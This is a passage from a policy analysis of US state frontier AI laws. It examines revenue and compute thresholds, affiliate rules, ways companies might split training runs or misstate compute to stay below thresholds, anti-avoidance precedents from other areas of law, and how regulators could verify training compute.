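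That wording closely follows a federal securities regulation, Rule 405, which does define control, as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. California's Corporations Code uses much the same general definition, although for certain transactions it requires more than half of the voting power. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, also uses a power-to-direct test in its cybersecurity regulation. Courts in all three states would probably adopt a similar test, and the department could settle the point for New York by rule.

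On this test, a shareholder can have control without holding the largest stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, but the foundation had control because it could appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI's own revenue is well above the $500 million threshold, so its status doesn't depend on counting either shareholder's revenue.

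### Minority investors and commercial partners

A minority investor that cannot direct the developer is not an affiliate, however much revenue it has. In early 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat, according to court filings obtained by the *New York Times*. Amazon had invested $8 billion for a minority stake and was Anthropic's main supplier of computing for training. On those facts, neither company controlled Anthropic, so neither company's revenue would have counted under the state tests.

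The terms of such partnerships are mostly confidential, which makes some classifications uncertain. A cloud company with a 20% stake might also be able to veto the laboratory's budget, or be the only supplier able to support its next training run. That would give it a great deal of influence, but the power to block decisions does not by itself let it direct the laboratory. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority drew a similar distinction under a different law in March 2025, when it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired de facto control.

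Out of Control points out that size thresholds also let large buyers outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue might pay a start-up $200 million to train a frontier model for it. The start-up is the frontier developer, and its revenue stays below $500 million if its other revenue is small. The retailer only uses the finished model. New York or Illinois could argue that the two companies are a group acting in concert, like companies that divide a training run, and therefore a single person whose revenue includes the retailer's.

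### Joint ventures

A joint venture is a company that two or more others set up and run together. If one partner can direct it, that partner's revenue counts. If ownership is split equally, the answer is less clear, because neither partner can make decisions without the other's agreement. A court might find that both partners control the venture jointly, or that neither does. If two companies with $50 billion in revenue each own equal shares of a laboratory with no revenue, the total is $100 billion if both control it and zero if neither does.

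OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank launched a joint venture with this structure, SB OAI Japan, in 2025. OpenAI owns half, and SoftBank companies own the other half. The venture sells AI services to Japanese businesses and is not known to train frontier models, so the question has not arisen. If it did train one, either partner's revenue would be enough to make it a large frontier developer, but that revenue would count only if the partner counted as controlling the venture.

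New York and Illinois include joint ventures in their definitions of a person, which confirms that a venture can be a frontier developer but does not by itself add the partners' revenue to the venture's. The state would still have to show that a partner controls the venture, or that the partners and the venture are acting in concert. Acting in concert should be easier to show if the partners jointly planned and paid for the training run. California's list of definitions has no equivalent wording, so the case there depends more heavily on control.

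### Laboratories with little or no revenue

An independent laboratory funded by investment can stay below the revenue threshold without a special corporate structure. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product on sale. Reuters reported that its investors included Alphabet and Nvidia. On those facts, Safe Superintelligence would not be a large frontier developer unless Alphabet, Nvidia or another large company controls it.

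It is less certain whether the laboratory is a frontier developer at all, because it has not said how much compute it uses. It could afford to become one. On the earlier assumptions about hardware and rental prices, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million, so $3 billion would pay for 24 such runs if the laboratory spent it on nothing else.

A very well-funded laboratory might pass the revenue threshold on interest alone. Cash reserves of $13 billion earn $520 million a year at 4%. Companies usually report interest separately from sales, but the laws don't specify whether it counts as gross revenue.

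### The calendar-year delay

The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory with high current revenue can temporarily remain outside the heavier duties. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. Throughout 2027, the test uses the 2026 figure, whatever the laboratory trains or sells that year. The laboratory becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

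Suppose that in March 2027 the laboratory releases a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has to publish the short factual report but not summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. When it becomes a large developer nine months later, its safety framework must cover all its frontier models, including this one. But the fuller transparency report, which includes those summaries, is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the laboratory leaves the March model unchanged, it may never have to publish the summaries for that model.

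Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the yearly audit duty begins 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, which in this example is 31 March 2028. The New York text has no comparable grace period for the framework, so the laboratory would have to prepare it during 2027.

Anthropic's growth shows how much can happen during the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $100 million to $1 billion during 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, revenue for the whole year was

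($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln 10 ≈ $390 million

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025. If the present test had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic would probably not have been a large frontier developer at any point that year on its own revenue. It would have been one if Google or Amazon had controlled it and it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic does not publish its compute totals. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the relevant year was 2025, and Anthropic's revenue for that year was clearly above $500 million.

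The delay also applies when revenue falls. A developer that earns $600 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028 is still large throughout 2028. Near the threshold, the timing of contracts matters too. If a customer pays $120 million on 1 December 2027 for a year's access, then under ordinary accounting $10 million counts toward 2027 and $110 million toward 2028. If "gross revenues" meant cash received, the full $120 million would count toward 2027.

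### Mergers and sales

A merger can change a laboratory's status under a revenue threshold faster than growth can. In March 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought X, the social network he also controlled. The *Wall Street Journal* had put xAI's annualised revenue at about $100 million in late 2024, while X took in more than $2 billion that year. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025.

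Before the merger, xAI's own revenue was below the threshold in the state laws. Had those laws applied then, xAI would have been a large frontier developer only if X was already an affiliate. That seems likely, because two companies controlled by the same individual can be affiliates of each other. The merger made this argument unnecessary by putting X in the same corporate group. xAI's status was not in doubt when SB 53 took effect, because X had belonged to the group for nine months of the preceding year. SpaceX, another company that Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026.

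The laws don't specify when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. On one reading, a developer counts its current affiliates' revenue from the previous year, so a start-up that a rich company buys in January 2027 becomes large immediately. On the other reading, the developer counts only revenue that a company earned while it was an affiliate, so the start-up becomes large in 2028.

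The two readings have the opposite effect when a group sells a laboratory. If a company with $50 billion in revenue gives up control of its laboratory in December 2027, and the laboratory has little revenue of its own, the laboratory stops being large immediately under the first reading but remains large through 2028 under the second. The first reading fits the phrase "together with its affiliates" slightly better, but it would let a group free its laboratory from the heavier duties by selling it shortly before a major release. However, the group would have to give up control of the laboratory, which is a lot to sacrifice to avoid a framework and some reports.

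### How legislators arrived at $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. The version of 8 July 2025 covered any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Amendments in mid-July added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

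By September, the bill's author had raised the figure to $500 million. The second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the 11 September hearing, lists the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It gives no calculation for the figure, which looks more like a result of bargaining than an estimate of compliance costs.

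The September version also introduced the lighter duties for smaller frontier developers. For a developer above 10^26 operations, the two changes together had mixed effects:

| Revenue in the preceding year | With the July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Above $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties then in the bill | Lighter duties |
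| Above $500 million | All duties then in the bill | All duties |

Developers in the middle row gained from the change, but those with almost no revenue went from having no duties to having some. The higher figure gives little extra time to a laboratory whose revenue grows tenfold a year, because its annualised revenue goes from $100 million to $500 million in a little over eight months, although the calendar-year rule can extend this to a full year.

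In New York, the same figure replaced the original RAISE Act's test of more than $100 million in total compute spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties. Some later summaries, including Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), still present the $100 million compute-cost test as current.

Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless she could replace it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The change from a compute-cost test to a revenue test matters most for laboratories with capital but no sales. Under the original act, one training run with a computing cost of $125 million would have made such a laboratory a large developer, but it can now repeat that run many times without becoming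 one.

### Arguments for and against a revenue threshold

The main objection is that a model is equally dangerous whoever trains it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this argument about SB 53 and asked for a law that focused on model risk instead of developer size. They relied on the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group warned that thresholds based on a whole company's characteristics could miss small developers with influential models and catch established firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

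The expert group cited DeepSeek as an example of a small but influential developer, and the trade groups repeated the example. DeepSeek is a poor example for SB 53 because DeepSeek-V3 was far below the compute threshold, so the company's revenue made no difference. A laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence would be a better example if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Out of Control adds that revenue thresholds distort competition, since two companies doing the same thing face different costs. They also make duties jump at the threshold. A developer with $500 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, but one more dollar brings all the others the next year. A company whose revenue is growing slowly might hold back sales to stay below the threshold. For a laboratory that expects to earn billions, holding back sales would cost far more than compliance.

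Supporters of the threshold mostly point to the cost of compliance. A safety framework, regular risk assessments and an audit need specialised staff, and that fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small company than on Google. Even Out of Control, which opposes the whole law, accepts that there is a practical case for sparing small firms, because the rules could otherwise protect incumbents from new competitors.

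Anthropic's letter in support of SB 53 gave a second reason, that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This is a good argument for a compute threshold but not for an additional revenue threshold, because the revenue test only matters for companies that have already trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations.

A better argument is that revenue is fairly easy to check. Companies already record it for investors and tax authorities, and outside accountants often audit it, whereas no established profession audits training compute. It is harder to decide which other companies' revenue to add to the developer's own.

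The argument about cost is weaker for a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors, because it can afford a compliance department before it has any customers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can pay only if sales are its main source of money. California's legislature seems to have regarded the exemption as provisional. In its findings, which Out of Control quotes, it accepted that smaller companies' models may need legislation later.

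### Duties below $500 million

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold is exempt from only part of each law. It still has the lighter duties, which are to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it chooses to publish a safety policy, it must not use the policy to mislead people about how it manages that risk.

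In California and Illinois it must also respect the whistleblower protections. ZwillGen notes that in California all frontier developers, not only large ones, may not adopt policies that stop covered employees from reporting dangers or violations. These employees can bring their own lawsuits, so this protection does not depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

Such a developer mainly avoids having to explain its approach to risk. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what large frontier developers must add to their transparency reports: summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their framework. A smaller developer's report can be complete without mentioning catastrophic risk.

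Enforcement is also weaker against developers below the revenue threshold. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025), as do the main civil penalties in New York and Illinois. California prosecutors might instead try the state's general Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large companies.

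## How do other laws stop firms from splitting up to stay below a threshold?

Companies were splitting up to stay below legal thresholds long before language models existed, and legislators have responded in at least four ways. Some laws automatically add together the figures of related companies. Others require the regulator to ignore an arrangement made to avoid the law, forbid companies to divide a business for that purpose, or make doing so a crime.

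The earlier example of two affiliates shows how each approach would apply to AI. Their parent has company A pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and company B add 4 × 10^25, so only the total exceeds the states' threshold of 10^26. On one reading of SB 53, no company in the group has any duties for this model.

### Adding the group's figures together

The US tax code treats companies under common ownership as a "controlled group". Section 1563 defines one type of group as a chain of companies "connected through stock ownership with a common parent corporation", in which the parent or another member owns at least 80% of each subsidiary by votes or value.

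Other laws use this definition for their own thresholds. The Affordable Care Act, for example, can penalise employers that have at least 50 full-time employees and don't offer them health insurance. If a parent owns two companies with 30 full-time employees each, the Act treats them as one employer with 60.

The tax authority only has to prove who owns each company, not what their motive was, and the ownership records already exist. An option to buy shares counts as owning them, so a parent company can't leave the group by selling shares to a friend and keeping the right to buy them back.

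The Supreme Court applied this kind of rule in *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer* (1982). At the time, each company paid a lower tax rate on the first part of its income, but companies in a controlled group had to share one allowance. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49% of a fertiliser company and most of a popcorn company. Another man owned the rest of the fertiliser company but none of the popcorn company.

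The Treasury counted both men's shares to reach 80%. The Court held that only people with shares in both companies counted, which left only Vogel's 77.49%, below the threshold. The companies were therefore not a controlled group, even though one man had a large majority of both. In 2004, Congress dropped the 80% requirement for groups of this type, but only for sharing tax brackets and similar allowances. It kept the requirement for other provisions that use the same definition.

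An aggregation rule would count A and B together because the parent owns both, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, whatever the parent's reason for dividing the work. But the parent could avoid an 80% rule by selling 21% of B's ordinary shares to an outside investor, and it would still choose B's directors. To avoid a 50% rule, it would have to sell at least half of B, giving up much more of the company to escape some reports.

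The state laws already have an affiliate test based on control, but they apply it only to revenue. A legislature could extend it to compute by adding little more than "together with its affiliates" to the definition of a frontier developer.

### Ignoring an arrangement made for avoidance

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large acquisition, and then to wait while the agencies review it. Under Rule 801.90 (FTC, 2010), the agencies disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

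In one of the rule's examples, the notification threshold is $50 million, and a company wants to buy a chain of 20 hardware stores for more than that. The buyer and seller sign five contracts, each for four stores and $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. No contract reaches the threshold, but the agencies would treat them as one $60 million purchase because the parties appear to have divided it to avoid filing a notification.

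An agency has to show both that the parties meant to avoid filing and that the transaction was reportable in substance. To judge purpose, FTC staff ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. If it did, a legitimate business reason is no defence. If the benefit came from something unrelated, such as a tax saving, and the parties avoided filing only as a side effect, the structure is not an avoidance device. An investor who deliberately buys shares worth slightly less than the threshold has done nothing wrong, because the purchase does not disguise a larger one that would be reportable in substance.

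The staff set out this test after a case against Canon and Toshiba. In 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical-equipment subsidiary before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for a merger review. A company created for the deal bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options on the rest, and formally neither purchase had to be reported.

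Canon used its options that December, after filing and receiving clearance. The agencies argued that Canon had really bought the subsidiary in March, because the special company had no stake in how well the business did. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each.

Rule 801.90 can also cover structures that an ownership test misses. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes how the British construction group Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in the American company Koppers in 1987, when the threshold was $15 million. Beazer then formed a partnership with two financial institutions. No partner held 50%, so under the HSR rules nobody controlled the partnership and it could buy more shares without filing. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares under agreements made in advance. The agencies called the partnership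 a device for avoidance, and Beazer paid $760,000.

If a frontier AI law had such a rule, the state would have to find out what the parent gained by moving the later training to B. If the gain was avoiding the law's duties, both stages would count as one run by one developer. The rule would probably not apply if B had handled reinforcement learning for all the group's models for years because it had the right engineers and chips. It would also not apply to a single company that stops at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, whatever its motive, because no larger run exists.

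Companies can also get much of what they want from a deal without making the kind of purchase the law covers. In December 2025, the chip maker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired its founder and core engineers. Neither the licence nor the hiring required an HSR filing. Two US senators suggested that this was avoidance. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 should not apply, because Groq still operates, can license its technology to others, and has no agreement to transfer the rest of the business later. An AI company that licensed a rival's half-trained model and hired the team behind it could make the same argument.

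### Forbidding the division itself

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run very large online platforms. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Other tests cover the company's size and how long the service has had that many users.

The act counts a controlled group as a single undertaking, so dividing the company doesn't help. Under Article 13, a company also "shall not segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds, and the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper if it does. For example, a company couldn't avoid designation by splitting a messaging service with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each. The Commission can demand information as soon as it suspects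 such a practice.

The European Commission can treat a company's services as one without proving that the company divided them to avoid the thresholds. Apple argued that its App Stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV were five separate services, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) treated them as one because developers and customers used all five to distribute and obtain apps, the same guidelines applied to developers on every device, and customers could buy some apps once and use them on all five.

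The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld this finding on 8 July 2026. Its *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) cites Article 13 as a reason to let the Commission consider every relevant factor when it decides whether several services are one. Neither the court nor the Commission had to find that Apple divided the App Store to escape the law. The case therefore supports a broad reading of "one service" but doesn't show how the Commission would prove deliberate splitting.

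The broad reading also has limits. The Commission accepted that Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems were separate services. The iPad system did not meet the user thresholds, so the Commission had to open an investigation to cover it and designated it only in April 2024, as Eunews (2024) reported.

A similar clause in a frontier AI law would forbid a developer from dividing the training of one model to escape the compute threshold. The state could easily show that A and B trained only one model, since B started from A's parameters and followed the parent's plan. To enforce the ban, the state would also have to prove that the developer divided the training for that purpose. It might not need to prove this if the law counted all the training that went into a model.

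### Making it a crime

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. 31 USC 5324 makes it a crime to "structure" a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", for example by depositing $25,000 in three parts. The offence applies even if the money was earned legally. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

The leading case is *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because the jury could convict him without finding that he knew structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid a report) was illegal.

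Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and divided the money to evade it, but not that the defendant knew doing so was a crime.

Some sanctions rules go further. The US Treasury's *Evasions; attempts; causing violations; conspiracies* (2022) prohibits any transaction that "evades or avoids" the regulations containing this rule, or that has the purpose of doing so.

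A state could make it an offence to divide a training run in order to escape an AI law. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone at the parent knew about the threshold and split the run between A and B because of it. An email showing this might be enough, but a plausible engineering reason in meeting minutes could create enough doubt for an acquittal. A conviction would also not produce the missing safety framework or transparency report, which is a serious weakness if the law's main purpose is disclosure.

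### What frontier AI laws contain

None of the three state laws appears to have an express anti-avoidance rule. The closest equivalent is a phrase in New York's and Illinois's definitions of "person" that covers a group acting in concert. It works more like an aggregation rule, because the state must prove that the firms coordinated their work but not why they did so. California's definitions lack the phrase.

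The EU AI Act also has no counterpart to Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, although the EU adopted the AI Act two years later. A recital in the AI Act mentions circumvention, but as a reason to cover AI systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. That rule deals with moving abroad rather than dividing a training run.

California's vetoed SB 1047 did let courts look past corporate boundaries. Under SB 1047's final text, a court had to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliates jointly liable, as far as other law allowed, if it found two things:

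- The affiliates had designed their corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability.
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

Suppose a parent company put its AI developer in a subsidiary with only $1 million in assets. The subsidiary trained a model at a computing cost of $125 million, broke the law and caused serious property damage. The penalty for a first violation of this kind could have reached 10% of the computing cost, or $12.5 million, and the court could have made the parent company pay any amount the subsidiary could not.

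The clause dealt only with liability, so it would not by itself have made A or B a developer. But SB 1047 also defined "person" the way New York and Illinois later did, so California could have argued that A and B were acting in concert and therefore counted as one developer.

Such a clause would conflict with how some states' company law treats affiliated companies. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) describes an act that lets courts treat two affiliated companies as one only on grounds that would also apply to a company and an individual. The legislature was responding to court decisions that had relied on features most corporate groups share. A state with a rule like this would need to say clearly that its AI law is an exception.

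Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan federal proposals for audits, incident reporting and evaluations before release, none of which has become law. A published summary of his survey mentions no anti-avoidance rule in any of them, but the summary is short and may have left one out. Representative Trahan's November outline changed how the FRONTIER Act would treat state laws, but there is no sign that it added an anti-avoidance rule.

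### What an AI clause would have to say

In plain words, a clause that covered compute, revenue and distillation could say the following:

1. When several companies train one model, add together the operations used by the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who trains the model on its behalf or by agreement with it. Treat them as one developer, and say which company must file the reports.
2. Count the revenue of the developer's affiliates, and of any company that pays for most of the training and receives most of the benefit.
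3. If a developer trains a model mainly on the outputs of a frontier model made by itself or an affiliate, treat the new model as a frontier model too, provided that it exceeds a minimum size or capability.
4. If the main purpose of any other arrangement is to keep a developer or model below a threshold, ignore the arrangement and apply the law to what the companies did in substance.
5. Do not apply any of this to a company merely because it trains a smaller model, publishes its weights without agreeing who will continue the training, or sells a finished model on ordinary terms.

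The first provision covers A and B regardless of the parent's motives. The second deals with a rich company that hires a start-up to train a model for it. A legislature could get a similar result by changing the definition of an affiliate. The Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 146*, a bill on companies' liability for each other's debts, defines an affiliate to include anyone who "acts in concert with" another person. In an AI law, that wording might count all of a partner's revenue even if the partner contributed little to the model.

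The third provision has to mention affiliates, or a corporate group could avoid it by training the teacher in one subsidiary and the student in another. The provision would also give developers much less reason to keep the teacher outside New York, because the student sold in New York would itself be a frontier model.

The word "mainly" would need a definition, and a developer could plan around that definition. In the earlier example, the student learns from 15 trillion tokens, 10 trillion of them written by the teacher. If "mainly" meant more than half, the developer could bring the teacher's share down to 48% by adding 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text, at an extra training cost of about $2.2 million on the earlier assumptions. If the developer added the text only to get below half, the state could use the fourth provision, but it would have to show that the text wasn't added to improve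 the model.

### Objections to such a clause

A company's purpose is hard to prove, because a well-advised company will not write down that it wants to escape a law and can nearly always give another reason for what it did. This problem mainly affects the fourth provision. The first three depend on facts such as who owned the companies, who agreed to do what, and how much data came from the teacher model, although a company may dispute those too.

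Authorities can also infer purpose from how a deal works, as they did with Canon. HSF Kramer lists signs that recur in the merger cases, such as an intermediary with no economic stake, full payment before the filing, and ownership that changes hands after clearance. For a divided training run, comparable signs would be that B has no other customers, A covers B's costs and risks, and the weights return to A at a price fixed in advance.

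Even so, agencies rarely use these rules. HSF Kramer describes only five cases that ended in penalties: three in 1988, one in 1992 and one in 2019. All five settled, so they provide little guidance from courts on how far the rule extends.

A broad clause might also discourage useful cooperation. Two start-ups that pool their chips because neither can afford a large run are not trying to avoid a threshold, but they would not know whether a regulator would agree. A developer that publishes its weights cannot know who will train the model further. The exceptions in the fifth provision would protect open releases and ordinary sales. The two start-ups would still count as one developer under the first provision, which seems right if they have jointly trained a model above 10^26 operations. With revenue below $500 million, they would have only the lighter duties.

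The reach of the fourth provision depends on its wording. Under the FTC staff's test, a sound business reason doesn't help a company if the benefit came from avoiding the filing. A narrower test, based on the main purpose, would leave more room for partnerships with mixed motives, but it would be easier to evade because a company could build up a second reason and claim it was the main one.

Criminal laws have to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. US courts can strike down vague ones and tend to read ambiguous ones in the defendant's favour. Requiring prosecutors to prove that a company meant to evade a threshold helps, because a company that has never heard of the threshold can't be trying to evade it.

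That protection is weaker when the government can take property without a conviction. In 2013, tax agents seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, because she kept making deposits below $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government later dropped the case. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

An AI law can avoid most of this problem by leaving out the offence. If the state decides that an arrangement falls under the fourth provision, it could order the company to publish the missing documents by a set date, and penalize it only if it fails to do so or has made false statements. A successful scheme would still gain the company some delay, but the company would not risk a large fine for misjudging an unclear rule.

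### Precise rules or general standards?

When a rule is precise, companies can work out in advance whether it covers them and how to avoid it. Beazer kept every partner below 50%, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit within US export limits. Precise rules can also miss cases that nobody arranged to avoid them, as the 80% rule did with Vogel's two companies.

A general standard is harder to plan around, but companies may not know what it requires until an authority applies it. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* criticises the court for deferring to the Commission when companies have no clear idea what evidence would change the Commission's mind. Official advice can also change: FTC staff said in 2003 that special dividends (one-off payments by a company to its shareholders) could never be avoidance devices under the merger rules, but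 later withdrew that advice.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write and general standards take more work to apply, so rules make more sense for conduct that happens often. Frontier training runs are rare, which favours a standard. But rare runs would also lead to few disputes, so courts would be slow to clarify the standard. The few developers near the threshold can afford legal advice, which can help them equally well to understand a vague standard or plan around a precise rule.

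The best combination for AI is probably a precise rule for affiliates and a narrow standard for everything else. A group can easily divide work between two subsidiaries, so the law should not require the state to prove a motive each time. Arrangements between independent companies are more varied and more often legitimate, so the state should still have to prove avoidance in those cases. Regulators could make the standard more predictable by publishing worked examples, as the FTC did with its example about hardware stores. The first example could be a company that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sends the weights to a partner, under a contract to buy them back once the training is finished.

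## Could a regulator tell that a developer was really over the threshold?

A developer that believes its models are below 10^26 operations files nothing under the state laws. A company that stopped at 9 × 10^25 therefore looks the same to an attorney general as one that reached 1.2 × 10^26 and filed nothing. The state has to suspect the second company before it can check anything.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the law relies on frontier companies to disclose how they manage risk and lets government bodies verify their claims. This approach works only if a company makes claims that can be checked. The report lists which companies to cover as one of California's early decisions, although state officials can only recommend changes to the definitions.

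### Duties before and near the threshold

The EU rules create records before anyone suspects a breach, starting with the provider's compute estimate before the large pre-training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before that run begins that it will pass the threshold. Months earlier, it knows roughly how many chips it will have but may not have settled the model's design.

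The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, including those below 10^25, to record the compute, training time and energy they used and to hand over the records on request. A provider that reports nothing because its total is 9 × 10^24 should therefore still have records the Commission can request.

Providers of openly released models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A provider that wrongly puts its open model below 10^25 will therefore also conclude that it can skip the records that would reveal the mistake. The European Commission still expects the provider to document the assumptions behind its estimate, but the guidelines setting out this expectation are not binding.

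The state laws place no duties on a developer below the threshold, so it doesn't have to estimate its compute, keep logs or write down a plan to stop short of 10^26 operations. Careful companies will keep records anyway, but others may have deleted theirs by the time anyone asks, since US companies generally have no duty to preserve such records until they expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

### Checking a declared figure

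If a developer has declared a figure, a regulator can compare the parameter-based estimate, C = 6 × P × D, with the hardware-based estimate, which uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how much of their capacity they used.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, for both calculations. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of use on Nvidia's H100 chips and utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the second method gives about 4.4 × 10^25, or 16% more. Some of the difference probably comes from failures and restarts, when the chips were in use but not training the model.

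Someone who knows only the size of the cluster can say much less. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Erben and colleagues say that large runs usually last two to four months, with utilisation of 20% to 60%. On those figures, the chips could have performed between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but it is too wide to show whether the model came close to the state threshold.

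Agreement between the two methods also doesn't prove that a declared figure is true. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips over 100 days, then tells a regulator that it used 9 × 10^25:

| | What the developer did | What it declares |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 37.5 trillion |
| **Parameter-based total** | **1.2 × 10^26** | **9 × 10^25** |
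| Chips and duration | 30,000 for 100 days | 30,000 for 100 days |
| Utilisation | 46% | 35% |
| **Hardware-based total** | **1.2 × 10^26** | **9 × 10^25** |

The declared totals match because the developer has changed one input in each calculation, and 35% is an ordinary utilisation rate. A modest difference between the totals would prove little, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They accept that a regulator cannot detect fraud by comparing a provider's own figures, and that the regulator or a trusted third party would need direct access to the hardware to do so.

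They suggest several further checks, each of which would help against some lies but not others:

- **Energy use** gives an independent estimate of how long the chips ran. In this example the developer told the truth about that, so its electricity bill would fit the false declaration too.
- **Benchmark results** could reveal a model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest. By the scaling formula used earlier, the difference between 9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations changes the reducible part of the loss by about 4%, which is too small to identify from test scores. Honestly reported distilled models would also look suspicious.
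- **Cloud companies' records** show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. They don't depend on the customer's honesty, but they usually give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. They are also less independent when the developer belongs to the cloud company or owns its data centres.

The definition of training compute affects how easily anyone can check it. Hardware logs record how busy a chip was but not which of the programs running on it did the work. Suppose a cluster's logs show 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the provider says 4 × 10^24 went into failed experiments, which the EU count leaves out. The regulator has to examine individual jobs to find out whether the model is above the 10^25 threshold. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend against excluding particular techniques from the count.

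### Finding an undeclared run

Finding an undeclared training run is harder than checking a declared one, because the regulator has to discover the company, model, dates and machines that a declaration would have identified. The task is easier if the developer sells the model, because the model's existence is then public and only the compute is in doubt. It is hardest if the company trains the model and uses it only internally.

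Only a few companies have enough chips for a run of this size, so regulators could list those companies and map their large clusters using public announcements, chip makers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. The 30,000-chip cluster in the example would have been too small to report, although the order separately required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

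Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The US Commerce Department adopted a rule of this kind on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s. The rule treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a potential violator.

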